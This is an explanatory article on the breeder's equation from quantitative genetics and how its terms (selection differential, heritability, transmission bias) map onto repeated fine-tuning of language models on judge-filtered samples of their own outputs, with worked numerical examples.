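# The breeder's equation and repeated training on selected model outputs: when predicted declines in a trait appear and when they do not

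## What does the breeder's equation say, and what is training on selected outputs?

The breeder's equation predicts how far the average of a trait, such as height, body weight or milk yield, will move in one generation when only some members of a population become parents. It comes from quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degrees and usually depend on many genes. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to artificial intelligence, where developers often train a model on a filtered part of its own outputs. In each round of this training, which is something like a generation, the model produces many candidate answers, a filter keeps some of them, and developers train the next version of the model on those.

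### The equation and its terms

A trait is any measurable characteristic that has an average and a spread. Examples are the body weight of cattle in a herd and the share of answers in which a language model chooses a gamble over a sure payment.

To use the equation, a breeder needs the average of the whole population and the average of the animals picked as parents. The selection differential, S, is the parents' average minus the population's average. The response, R, is the average of the next generation minus the average of the population before selection. The equation connects the two:

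R = h²S

The factor h² is the heritability, the share of the trait's variance that comes from additive genetic differences. These are differences in the summed effects of the individual gene copies that parents pass on. The exponent is part of the symbol, so a heritability of one half is written h² = 0.5.

Discover's *Breeding the breeder's equation* gives an example in which a population averages 100, the chosen parents average 125, and the heritability is 0.5. The selection differential is 125 − 100 = 25, and the response is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. The offspring should therefore average 112.5, halfway between the old average and their parents' average.

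The other half disappears because a breeder sees only the measured trait, not what caused it. Some of the chosen animals have favourable genes, some had good feed or a mild winter, and most had a little of both. Their offspring inherit only the genes and grow up, on average, in ordinary conditions. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives a formula for a single parent. If the parent measures z in a population with average μ, the best estimate of its breeding value (the part of its genetic advantage that it passes on) is h²(z − μ). Averaging this over all the chosen parents gives the response, h²S.

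Offspring can fall back towards the population average even when genes alone determine the trait, so luck is not the only cause. Discover works through a case with two genes, each with equally common dominant and recessive versions. An individual scores one point for each gene at which it carries at least one dominant copy, and the population averages 1.5. If a breeder keeps only the individuals that score 0 or 1, these parents average about 0.86 and their offspring about 0.98. S is therefore −0.64, R is −0.52 and the heritability is 0.81, even though the environment plays no part. Parents pass on single copies of genes, and these form new pairs in the offspring, which undoes some of the parents' difference from the average. The case also shows that the equation applies to downward selection, where below-average parents should have offspring that are below average by a smaller amount.

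Without selection, the average of a trait should not change. *Quant. Gen. IV*, a set of university lecture notes, illustrates this with a graph of offspring against parents. Tall parents have children somewhat shorter than they are, and short parents have children somewhat taller, but under random mating these differences cancel and the average stays the same. Sometimes the average changes during transmission from parents to offspring even without selection. This is called transmission bias, and the simple breeder's equation leaves it out. The equation also makes other assumptions, including a linear relation between parents and offspring.

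Breeders can also divide a measured response R by the selection differential S to get the realised heritability. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* uses figures from a long-running selection experiment on corn in Illinois. In 1897 the oil content of the kernels averaged 4.78 per cent. The 24 individuals chosen for breeding averaged 5.2 per cent, and their offspring averaged 5.1. The selection differential was therefore 0.42 and the response 0.32, which makes the realised heritability about 0.76. The calculation requires three averages and no knowledge of genes, so the same ratio can also describe a series of trained models.

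### Where the equation came from

The observation behind the breeder's equation predates modern genetics. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents, after multiplying every woman's height by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale. On average, the children deviated from the population average by two-thirds as much as their parents did. Parents who are 9 cm above average should therefore have children who are 6 cm above average (Bernardo, 2020, *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding*). Galton thought the shortfall came from remote ancestors, who as a group are average and so dilute the parents' influence by a fixed proportion. In 1918, the statistician R. A. Fisher provided the genetic explanation. He showed that many genes with small effects could produce the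 family resemblances that Galton's successors had measured, and he separated the effects that parents transmit from those they do not.

Jay Lush, who taught animal breeding at Iowa State University from 1930 to 1966, turned this theory into a rule for farmers. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* calls the equation's origin "somewhat unclear", finds elements of it in a 1903 paper by Karl Pearson, and credits Lush's 1937 work with popularizing it. But according to Lohmann Information's *Jay Lush*, a memoir by a former student, the 1937 edition of Lush's textbook *Animal Breeding Plans* does not contain the equation. The 1945 edition states it in words: the population improves by only a fraction of the selection differential. Lush named that fraction "heritability", but he never used the phrase "breeder's equation".

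### One round of training on selected outputs

A language model is a program that writes text in small pieces, drawing each piece at random from a list of probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further, usually shorter, training on a chosen set of examples, which makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Often people or stronger models write the examples. In training on selected outputs, the model itself writes them, and a filter picks which ones to use. Because the model draws each piece at random, six attempts at the same question can give six different answers for the filter to choose from.

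One pass through such a loop is a round. The project write-up *value dynamics*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple version of the loop, with measurements borrowed from selection theory. The project first fine-tuned two small open models, with four billion and seven billion parameters, to show a particular tendency, such as a taste for risky gambles. Each round then went as follows.

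1. The model writes six answers to each prompt. The candidates form the pool.
2. A judge compares each answer with an alternative answer.
3. The two answers that the judge prefers go into the kept set, and the other four drop out.
4. The author fine-tunes the model on the kept set.
5. The new model answers a separate group of prompts, and the author measures the trait again. For the gambling tendency, that means counting the share of answers that pick the risky option.

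The next round starts from the model that the previous round produced. A judge here means whatever scores the outputs. It can be a person, a program that checks answers against a known solution, another model, or the model being trained. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, describes methods in which a model grades its own outputs and then trains towards higher grades.

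In the terms of the breeder's equation, the pool stands in for the population and the kept set for the chosen parents. The selection differential is the trait's average in the kept set minus its average in the pool. The response is the new model's average minus the old model's. If 50 per cent of the answers in a pool choose the gamble, 70 per cent of the kept answers do, and the next model chooses it 65 per cent of the time, then S is 20 percentage points, R is 15, and the realised heritability is 0.75. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

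The filter may select for a trait other than the one an observer measures. For example, a judge may reward correct arithmetic while an observer measures politeness. If correct answers happen to be curt, the kept set will be less polite than the pool. Geneticists call this kind of change in an unselected trait a correlated response.

### Where developers use such loops

Two early forms of the method are STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, describes STaR as repeatedly generating chains of reasoning, filtering them and fine-tuning on what remains. In a simple version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, used as a baseline in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model writes eight responses to each prompt, and the first one that passes a program's checks goes into the training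 set. Prompts with no passing response are left out.

Developers now combine this step with other kinds of training in large systems. The technical report *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model of about 30 billion parameters for robots and other physical tasks. Its developers first improved the model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to numerical rewards for its outputs. They then sampled outputs from the improved model, filtered them, and used the outputs that passed to train a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from before the reasoning training. A final stage of reinforcement learning produced the model they deployed.

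Each round of training can start either from the model that the previous round produced (continued training) or from the original model (restarted training). *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) uses continued training for a model that learns to ask questions about images. The current model proposes questions, the original model filters them, and the filtered set trains the next model. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains a system that operates computers by itself, restarting from the same base checkpoint each round and adding the new data to the old. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) also reports restarting for another computer-using model, but its refreshed training data come from teacher models and human demonstrations, so it is a better example of restarting than of self-training.

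Continued training is closer to biological descent, because the altered parameters carry over to the next round. If training restarts each round, a change from an earlier round can survive only through the data.

### Two meanings of "drift"

Both teams that restart say they do so to avoid "optimization drift", by which they mean unwanted changes that build up when developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Population geneticists use "drift" to mean something else, and the difference matters for any forecast.

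In genetics, drift is the undirected change that comes from sampling a finite number of parents. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) uses the term in the same sense for text. In its simplest model, a program learns the frequency of each word in a collection, generates new text at those frequencies, and then learns from the new text. Because nothing favours or disfavours any word, a word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. Its actual frequency still varies by chance, and rare words can disappear. If a word has frequency p and the new batch contains M words, the chance that the word is absent is (1 − p)^M. A word that makes up one in a thousand has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000 words, and roughly one chance in 22,000 of being absent from a batch of 10,000. If the new text completely replaces the old, a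 word absent from one batch cannot return in later ones.

Writers on AI more often use "drift" to mean change in a particular direction, which is nearly the opposite of the random change geneticists mean by it. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the positions that models take on value-laden questions at successive points in their training. The changes it measures come largely from the training data, because fine-tuning quickly brings a model's positions into line with those in its training examples.

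Repeating an experiment helps distinguish chance from a consistent push. If ten runs start from the same model and only chance affects the trait, some will end higher and some lower, but their combined average should stay near the starting point. A consistent push also moves that average. Below, "random drift" means the effect of chance in a finite sample, and "directional change" means movement of the average in one direction, whatever its cause.

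### The question

*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which presents a weather-reporting model, selects outputs for training much as a breeder selects parents. An output must give a fully correct answer and meet other requirements to enter the training set. The filter keeps at most two outputs per question. If more than two qualify, it prefers those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter length. The filter is mainly meant to ensure correct answers, but the outputs it keeps may well be shorter than average. If they are, should we expect the next model to write shorter answers, and how much shorter?

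Suppose the pool averages 400 words and the kept set 300, so that S is −100. With a realised heritability of 1, the next model would average 300 words. At 0.5 it would average 350, and at 0 it would stay at 400. The predicted decline therefore depends on the realised heritability, which may be small. If the short answers were chosen over longer answers to the same questions, fine-tuning can teach the model to answer more briefly. But if most of them came from easy questions, which the model already answered briefly, fine-tuning would do little to shorten its answers. Biologists have faced the same difficulty with wild animals and in the long dispute over whether human intelligence is in genetic decline. The parents were measurably below average, but the predicted fall did not always appear.

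## Under what conditions does the equation hold?

The breeder's equation relies on a straight-line relation between parents and offspring and on a few other assumptions that are easy to overlook. If one of them is false, the trait may decline less than predicted, stay the same or increase.

### From a straight line to R = h²S

Imagine a graph with one point for each pair of parents. The horizontal position is the pair's average trait value, z, and the vertical position is the average of their offspring, z′. If the points scatter around a straight line, then

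z′ = μ + b(z − μ) + e

Here μ is the population average and b is the slope of the line. The residual e is a family's offspring average minus the value the line predicts. If the line predicts 105 and the offspring average 103, the residual is −2. The residuals average zero over the whole population.

To predict the next generation, we average both sides of the regression equation over the selected parents. Their average z − μ is, by definition, the selection differential S. If the residuals of the selected families also average zero, their offspring average μ + bS. Subtracting the old average μ gives R = bS, and substituting the heritability h² for the slope b gives R = h²S.

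Besides the straight line, *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives two conditions for this derivation. Whatever makes some parents reproduce more than their trait would suggest must be unrelated to whatever makes their offspring depart from the line. And the average must stay where it is when there is no selection. The last step, from b to h², needs more. According to Turelli (2017), in *Fisher's infinitesimal model*, parents and offspring must experience the same range of environments, and they must resemble each other only because they share gene copies, without interactions between genes. (Turelli also locates the equation in a footnote on page 84 of Lush's 1937 textbook, the edition in which Lush's former student reported that it does not appear.)

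### The Price equation

In papers of 1970 and 1972, George Price derived an equation that needs none of these assumptions:

change in the average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

In this equation, w is the number of offspring that a parent or pair leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and z is the trait. Δz is the average trait value of a pair's offspring minus the pair's own value. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. E is the average over all potential parents, including those that leave no offspring.

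The first term, the effect of selection, is the selection differential S, written to cover any pattern of reproduction. The second term is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by the number of offspring in each family.

Four imaginary pairs of animals show how the terms work.

| Pair's average weight, z (kg) | Number of offspring, w | Offspring's average weight (kg) | Difference, Δz (kg) |
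|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – | – |
| 20 | 1 | 22.5 | +2.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 27.5 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 2 | 32.5 | −7.5 |

The pairs average 25 kg. If each pair counts once per offspring, the parents average (20 + 30 + 40 + 40)/4 = 32.5 kg, so the first term is 32.5 − 25 = 7.5 kg. The second term is (2.5 − 2.5 − 7.5 − 7.5)/4 = −3.75 kg. The terms add to 3.75 kg, so the average rises from 25 to 28.75 kg.

These offspring lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.5, so the breeder's equation gives the same answer, 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75. The breeder's equation accounts for the offspring's fall back towards the average through h², while the Price equation accounts for it in the second term. Biologists often drop the second term for simplicity, but Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, calls that foolish when z is the measured trait, because the term then includes the often large effect of imperfect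 heritability.

Writing S as a covariance also helps with measurement. A breeder who keeps every animal above a cut-off divides the herd into parents and non-parents, whereas reproductive success in nature usually varies by degrees. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, shows that the covariance gives the selection differential in both situations. It also corrects for chosen parents that leave different numbers of offspring. Suppose a breeder picks two animals that measure 110 and 130 from a population that averages 100. Their average is 20 above the population's, but if the first leaves three offspring and the second leaves one, the effective selection differential is (3 × 10 + 1 × 30)/4 = 15.

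The Price equation holds for any population because it only divides up a total. Some biologists think this makes it empty. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is an identity, and had called it a tautology as early as 1995, but values it for separating selection from every other cause of change. The critics have a point about forecasting, because nobody can calculate the second term without already knowing how the offspring turned out. The breeder's equation can forecast because it makes an assumption about the offspring.

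Putting the straight line into the Price equation shows exactly what the breeder's equation assumes. Allow also for some influence that shifts all offspring by the same amount, c. The result is

R = bS + c + Cov(w, e)/w̄

where R is the whole observed change in the average. The last term is the covariance between the parents' number of offspring and the part of the offspring's trait that the line fails to predict. Equation of the Month (2013), a blog, gives the same three-part formula with h² as the slope. To get from here to R = h²S, five things must be true:

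- Offspring follow their parents along a straight line.
- The average does not shift in transmission when there is no selection.
- Parents and offspring live in the same range of environments.
- The parents' genes for the trait affect their reproductive success only through the trait itself.
- The slope of the line equals the heritability.

The numerical cases below are invented, except where the text names a source.

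### A curved relation

When the line relating offspring to parents is curved, S alone is not enough to predict the response. Suppose a population's average size is 100, and parents of size 100, 110 and 120 have offspring averaging 100, 108 and 110. One breeder picks only parents of size 110, and another picks equal numbers at 100 and 120. Both have a selection differential of 10, but the first gets a response of 8 and the second a response of 5, so no single heritability fits both. A gene with a large effect and a dominant version can produce such a curve.

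The equation can also fail when the regressions of offspring on parents are linear, if their slopes differ between the sexes. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example using Coyne and Beecham's estimates for bristle number in fruit flies. Sons resembled their mothers (slope 0.39) much more than their fathers (0.13), while daughters resembled their mothers (0.32) and fathers (0.40) about equally. Suppose the selected fathers have two bristles more than average and the selected mothers have one fewer, so that the parents together average half a bristle above the mean. Daughters should then gain 0.40 × 2 − 0.32 × 1 = 0.48 bristles, even though their mothers were below average. Sons should change by 0.13 × 2 − 0.39 × 1 = −0.13 bristles, a loss even though their fathers were above average.

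### Transmission bias

Transmission bias can completely offset a predicted decline. For a population that averages 100, with a selection differential of −4 and a slope of 0.5, the breeder's equation predicts a fall to 98. If offspring average 2 points higher than the line predicts for some reason unrelated to selection, the population average stays at 100.

The usual remedy is a control group, bred from parents picked at random. In this case the control offspring would average 102, and the offspring of the selected parents would average 2 points less, as predicted. Turelli defines R as the average of offspring produced with selection minus the average they would have had without it. By that definition the response is −2, even though the population's average never changed. Finding out whether selection lowered the average therefore requires a control group or some substitute for one.

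Queller lists several sources of such bias, including mutation and selection within the parents (for instance, between their cells or gene copies). Past selection can be another, because it builds up particular combinations of genes. As random mating breaks these up, the trait's average can keep changing after selection has stopped.

A control group corrects only for a bias that affects all families alike. If parents with large broods feed each chick less, the offspring of the most successful parents will fall short of the line. A control group in which every pair has the same number of chicks will not show this shortfall. The effect belongs in the term Cov(w, e)/w̄.

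### An environment that changes between generations

The environment can change the average directly. Suppose a field of plants averages 50 cm, the chosen parents average 60 cm, and the heritability is 0.4. The next crop should average 54 cm, but a drought makes every plant 6 cm shorter, so the crop averages 48 cm. A breeder who compared the two years would calculate a realised heritability of −2/10 = −0.2 and might conclude that selection had made the plants shorter. Seed from unselected plants, sown in the same dry year, would have produced plants averaging 44 cm, and comparing the two crops would have shown the 4 cm gain from selection.

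If the environment also changes the heritability, a control group cannot correct the forecast. Suppose the additive genetic variance is 40 and everything else contributes 60, so the heritability is 40/100 = 0.4. In a less even field, where everything else contributes 160, the heritability of the same plants falls to 40/200 = 0.2. Selecting parents there that are 10 cm taller than average should produce a gain of 2 cm instead of 4 cm. A heritability measured in a greenhouse may therefore poorly predict the response to selection outdoors.

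Sometimes selection itself changes the environment. Queller gives the example of a population with too many females, in which mothers who bear more sons leave more descendants. As their sons become common, each male has more competitors, and the advantage of bearing sons shrinks. The total gain in fitness is then smaller than the selection term alone.

### A third factor behind both the trait and reproduction

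Good nutrition can make an animal both heavier and more fertile. Heavy animals will then leave more offspring even if weight itself has no effect on fertility. In the next case, four groups of equal size differ in their genes for weight and in their food. Each group breeds within itself, and all the offspring get average food.

| Genetic effect (kg) | Effect of food (kg) | Weight (kg) | Offspring per pair | Offspring's average weight (kg) |
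|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +5 | 60 | 3 | 55 |
| +5 | −5 | 50 | 1 | 55 |
| −5 | +5 | 50 | 3 | 45 |
| −5 | −5 | 40 | 1 | 45 |

The population averages 50 kg. With each parent counted once per offspring, the parents average 52.5 kg, so the selection differential S is 2.5 kg. Half the variance in weight is genetic, which makes the heritability 0.5 and the predicted response 1.25 kg. The actual response is zero, since the offspring also average 50 kg.

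The prediction fails for the two groups that weigh 50 kg. Because their weights are the same, the parent-offspring line predicts offspring of 50 kg for both. But the well-fed group with the poorer genes leaves three times as many young, and these weigh only 45 kg. Here Cov(w, e)/w̄ is −1.25, which exactly cancels the predicted gain.

The geneticist Alan Robertson addressed this problem in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle* (1966). Farmers cull cows partly for low milk yield and partly for other reasons, many of them unrecorded. Because so little is known about the causes, Robertson concluded that it is "not permissible" to predict the genetic gain in milk yield by multiplying the selection differential by the heritability. The calculation works only if a genetic advantage in yield helps a cow stay in the herd as much as an equal advantage from non-genetic causes,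 such as good feeding.

Robertson's alternative goes directly to the part of the trait that parents pass on. If g is an animal's breeding value, then

R = Cov(w, g)/w̄

The response equals the genetic covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an animal's number of offspring divided by the average number. In the example above, animals with good and poor genes both leave two offspring on average, so the covariance and the predicted response are both zero. Nobody can observe a breeding value directly, so Robertson proposed comparing groups of offspring from the same parent. If groups with a high average yield also survive better, the covariance between average yield and average survival measures the genetic gain. Averaging over many half-siblings removes much of the effect of luck in individual feeding.

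Robertson's result is the Price equation applied to breeding values, with the second term left out. That omission is easier to defend here, because offspring inherit their parents' breeding values on average. Queller then recovers the breeder's equation in a few steps. Describe fitness as a straight-line function of the trait, w = a + βz + ε, where a is a constant, β is a slope and ε is a residual. The covariance of w with g is then β times the covariance of z with g, plus the covariance of ε with g. The covariance of z with g is the additive genetic variance, V_A. If ε and g are unrelated, only βV_A remains. And because β is Cov(w, z) divided by the total variance of the trait, V_P, the response becomes

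R = [Cov(w, z)/w̄] × [V_A/V_P] = S × h²

The equation depends on ε and g being unrelated, which Queller calls the separation condition. Factors other than the trait, such as accidents and disease, can affect reproduction to any degree, provided that animals with the same measured trait but different genes for it reproduce equally well on average.

Breeders largely meet the condition because they choose parents for the trait itself. Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson (2010), in *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies*, argue that natural populations are likely to violate it seriously, and recommend using Robertson's covariance instead. The two methods can give very different predictions. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution*, studied the weight of wild Soay sheep in Scotland. The breeder's equation predicted a gain of 0.57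 kg per generation, while Robertson's covariance predicted almost none.

The covariance method gives the size of the expected change but not its cause. The covariance may come from selection on the trait, from selection on another trait that shares some of its genes, or from random drift. Forecasting the next generation does not require knowing which of these is responsible, but forecasting under different conditions probably does, because the cause may no longer be operating.

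### Is the slope the same thing as heritability?

Textbooks usually define heritability as a ratio of variances, V_A/V_P, and use the slope of offspring on parents to estimate it. *An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation* (Heywood, 2005) instead puts the slope in the equation and treats the ratio as an approximation to it. The approximation can be poor. Suppose the ratio is 0.4, but well-fed parents also feed their young well, which raises the slope to 0.6. The variance ratio then predicts a response of 4 to a selection differential of 10, but the actual response is 6 for as long as the feeding advantage carries over.

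Heywood splits the total change in a trait into five parts that add up exactly. The first is the straight-line response, bS. Three others are forms of transmission bias, one constitutive and two induced. The fifth is a "spurious response to selection", which arises when parents' reproductive success is related to their offspring's trait in a way that the parents' own trait does not predict. In the feeding example, the sheep-like animals' spurious response happened to cancel the straight-line response. Heywood finds that all five parts are generally nonzero in ordinary populations with two sexes, dominant genes and inbreeding.

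A researcher can also choose whether to measure the slope over all potential parents, as if none had yet undergone selection, or only over those that reproduce, weighted by their number of offspring. Heywood prefers the second slope, although it is unconventional, because the next generation comes from the parents that bred. The first is more practical for forecasting because it is available before selection. The two slopes agree when the relation is a straight line and reproduction is unrelated to the residuals.

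### Must the trait follow a normal distribution?

Many derivations of the breeder's equation assume that breeding values and environmental effects are both normally distributed, which guarantees a linear relationship between the trait values of parents and offspring. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, objects that breeding values are unobservable, so nobody can check their distribution directly. A measured trait can look normally distributed even when the distribution of breeding values has two separate peaks, as it may after a breeder mixes two breeds.

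An example with only a few possible values shows the difficulty. Half the animals have a breeding value of −10 and half have +10, and luck adds −10, 0 or +10 to each animal's score with equal probability, so the heritability is 0.6. If a breeder keeps every animal that scores at least 10, the selection differential is 15. If a stricter breeder keeps only those that score 20, it is 20. The breeder's equation predicts responses of 9 and 12, but both breeders get 10, because every animal they keep has a breeding value of +10 and the stricter threshold selects only for more luck.

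Houchmandzadeh ran a simulation of this kind with a million individuals and a two-peaked distribution of breeding values. The ratio of R to S changed with the cut-off. Houchmandzadeh also proved that the ratio stays the same under every form of selection only if the distributions of breeding values and environmental effects are related in a particular way. Two normal distributions meet this condition and give a ratio of h². Some other pairs give a constant ratio that is not h².

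The paper offers a substitute for cases in which the selection itself follows a bell curve, so that individuals near some optimum are the most likely to reproduce and the chance declines on both sides. Let S′ be the distance of the selected parents' average from the optimum, and R′ the distance of their offspring's average. If environmental effects are normal and genetic effects simply add up, then R′ = j²S′, where

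j² = (σ_W² + σ_E²)/σ_W²

Here σ_W is the width of the selection curve and σ_E² is the environmental variance. If σ_W² is 100 and σ_E² is 50, then j² is 1.5, and parents that average 4 units below the optimum have offspring that average 6 units below it. The formula holds for any distribution of breeding values, but it does not apply to selection by a cut-off, which breeders commonly use.

Selection distorts a bell curve, so even a population that starts out normal should not stay exactly normal. Turelli and Barton (1990), in *Dynamics of polygenic characters under selection*, analysed selection without assuming any particular distribution of breeding values. In *Genetic and statistical analyses of strong selection on polygenic traits* (1994), they tested how much error the assumption of normality causes, using both severe cut-offs and selection that favours the two extremes over the middle.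 They found that when very many genes each have a tiny effect, the normal approximation predicts the average and the genetic variance accurately, even under intense selection.

Reproduction undoes much of the distortion that selection causes in the distribution of breeding values. Each pair's offspring inherit a random half of each parent's genes, so their breeding values form a bell curve around the parents' average, and combining many such families smooths the population's distribution again. Turelli concedes that this is not a proof. For the population as a whole, mathematicians can rigorously justify the bell-curve approximation only when selection is very weak or itself follows a bell curve. But the errors stay fairly small across a wide range of models with intense selection and only a moderate number of genes.

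The disagreement is therefore mostly about which populations to consider. Houchmandzadeh accepts the result for traits that depend on very many genes, and is concerned with traits that depend on few and with recent crosses between breeds. For a trait such as human height, to which hundreds of genes contribute, normality is probably the least troublesome assumption. Turelli and Barton conclude something similar about artificial selection, where measured responses often differ from predicted ones. Selection causes departures from normality by building up combinations of genes, but they argue that these departures are too small to explain the differences. Their argument covers the early generations. After about ten, changes in the frequencies of individual genes probably dominate the genetic variance, and the forecast then depends on details that the breeder's equation leaves out.

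## What corresponds to heritability and selection when a model learns from its own outputs?

Every term in the breeder's equation has a counterpart in a round of training, and most are easier to measure there than in a herd. A developer can draw thousands of answers from a model, score each one and see which ones the filter keeps. Heritability is harder because a model has no genes, so a trait's variance has no genetic share to calculate. The ratio of the response to the selection differential, R/S, still exists, and it depends on how training works.

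| Term | In a herd | In one round of training |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, σ | Standard deviation of the trait among the animals | Standard deviation of the trait among the model's answers |
| Selection intensity, i | How far the chosen animals exceed the average on the breeder's ranking, in standard deviations | How far the kept answers exceed the average on the judge's score, in standard deviations |
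| Selection differential, S | Parents' average minus herd average | Kept average minus pool average |
| Response, R | Offspring's average minus the old herd average | New model's average minus the old model's |
| Realised heritability, R/S | Depends largely on how much of the variation is genetic | Depends on how closely the new model reproduces the kept answers |
| Transmission bias | Change in the offspring without selection | Change after fine-tuning on answers kept at random |

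The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, roughly the typical distance of a value from the average.

### How strongly a judge selects

The size of S depends on how many candidates compete for each place in the kept set, how much they vary, and how closely the judge's score follows the trait:

S = i · ρ · σ

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and the trait. It runs from −1, when answers with less of the trait always score higher, to +1, when answers with more of it always score higher. The formula follows from a linear relationship between score and trait. The kept answers score i standard deviations above the mean on average, and each standard deviation of score corresponds to an average change of ρ standard deviations in the trait. Multiplying iρ by σ converts the result into the trait's own units.

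Breeders look up i in tables. For a large, normally distributed population, the livestock chapter *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response* gives 0.80 for keeping the top half, 1.76 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth. These values are too high for a training loop that compares only a few answers to each prompt, because small groups contain fewer extremes. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two answers averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03 and the best of eight 1.42. The best two of six average about 0.95, while the top third of a large population would average 1.09. Sampling eight candidates instead of four takes twice the compute but increases S by only 38 per cent.

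Suppose a model's answers average 400 words with a standard deviation of 80, and the judge tends to score shorter answers slightly higher (ρ = −0.3). Keeping the highest-scoring of four answers gives an S of 1.03 × (−0.3) × 80, or about −25 words. Keeping the shortest of the four instead would give a ρ of −1 and an S of about −82 words. If the judge's score is unrelated to length, S is zero on average, however many candidates the model writes.

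The *value dynamics* project, which trained models towards or away from gambling, uses almost the same formula. It calls ρ "agreement" and forecasts S as spread times agreement before the judge picks any answers. Over 367 rounds, the forecasts accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the actual differences between the kept answers and the full pool. Leaving out i probably made little difference, because the project kept two of every six answers, which makes i close to 1.

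The formula works less well for a yes-or-no trait near its limit. If five of six answers already choose the gamble, the standard deviation is 37 percentage points, and the formula with i = 0.95 and a perfect judge gives an S of 35 points. But at most 100 per cent of the kept answers can choose the gamble, so S can be at most 17 points.

Judges also make mistakes, and *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) measured how much those mistakes lowered scores in 100 groups of seven candidates. Picking at random gave an average score of 29.93, and always picking the best candidate would have given 60.06. Picking by the system's own ratings gave 50.19 when feedback anchored those ratings and 44.06 when it did not, which are 67 and 47 per cent of the possible gain over random picking. If the straight line holds, these percentages estimate ρ, because a perfect judge would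 achieve a gain of iσ and an imperfect one achieves iρσ.

### What a model inherits

The six answers that a model writes to one prompt all come from the same parameters and differ only by chance. The nearest biological equivalent is a group of genetically identical animals, some of them heavier because they happened to eat better. Heritability within the group is zero, so breeding from the heaviest would not make the next generation heavier.

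Yet fine-tuning a model on the riskiest of its six answers does make it riskier, because developers train the next model on the answers themselves. Even if the model chose the gamble by chance, the next model learns from that answer as much as from any other. Biologists would call this the inheritance of acquired characteristics. It doesn't happen when an animal gains weight in a good summer, because the animal passes on its genes and not the weight.

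If fine-tuning fits the kept set perfectly, the new model gives each kind of answer exactly as often as it appears in that set. The new model's average then equals the kept average, so R = S and the realised heritability is 1. *value dynamics* uses this as its one-round forecasting rule, so it has no heritability to estimate. In its experiments, the average after training was close to the kept average but not exactly equal to it.

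The animal breeders' own version of the equation makes the comparison more precise. *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response* writes the response per generation as

R = i · r · σ_A

where σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values, and r, the accuracy, is the correlation between estimated and true breeding values. For broiler chickens with i = 2.06, r = 0.65 and σ_A = 134.2 grams, the expected gain is 180 grams per generation. A model that fits its kept set perfectly has a response of iρσ, which has the same form. The judge's score takes the place of the estimated breeding value, and the trait of the answer takes the place of the true one.

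Errors therefore affect breeding and training loops differently. When a breeder ranks animals by their own measurements, r equals the square root of the heritability, so variation that the animals cannot pass on makes selection less accurate. In a training loop, a poor judge reduces S but need not reduce R/S. Two loops whose judges have ρ of 0.8 and 0.2 can both have a realised heritability of 1, although the second moves only a quarter as far per round.

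Realised heritability can also exceed 1. Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model less random, so that it gives the most common kind of kept answer more often than that kind appears in the kept set. Suppose a model chooses gambles 50 per cent of the time, trains on a kept set in which 70 per cent of the answers are gambles, and then chooses gambles 80 per cent of the time. S is 20 points and R is 30, so realised heritability (R/S) is 1.5.

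The rule R = S is a reasonable starting point only for training that imitates the kept answers, because some other methods do not train the model towards the kept average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, so it can keep increasing this difference in likelihood after the model has matched the preferred answers. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* reports that repeated DPO amplified a trait, while ordinary fine-tuning in a similar set-up did not.

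### What lowers realised heritability

The simplest cause of a realised heritability below 1 is too little training. If S is −100 words and the developer stops training when the model's mean has moved 40 per cent of the way to the selected mean, R is −40 words and the realised heritability is 0.4. Biology has no real equivalent, because a calf always inherits a full set of genes.

With few steps, the ratio can also depend on how common the behaviour already is. Consider a model with a single parameter, θ, that chooses a gamble with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). One small training step on the kept set changes θ by ηS, where η is the step size, and so changes p by about

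R ≈ η · p(1 − p) · S

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gambles half the time, 0.09 when it gambles one time in ten, and about 0.01 when it gambles one time in a hundred. The same selection differential therefore moves a rare behaviour much less per step. The figures will differ for large networks, where many behaviours share billions of parameters. But a realised heritability measured on a common behaviour may not predict that of a rare one well, unless training continues until the model fits the kept set.

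Another cause is poor generalisation. Developers fine-tune on one group of prompts and usually measure the trait on another. A model might learn from its kept answers to take more risks in questions about lotteries but change little in questions about pensions. If S is 20 points, and the model moves by 20 points on lotteries but only 8 on pensions, the realised heritability is 1 on the first test and 0.4 on the second. Both figures are correct, so anyone making a forecast has to specify the test prompts. The old and new models also have to answer the same test prompts, or a difference between two sets of questions will look like a response to selection.

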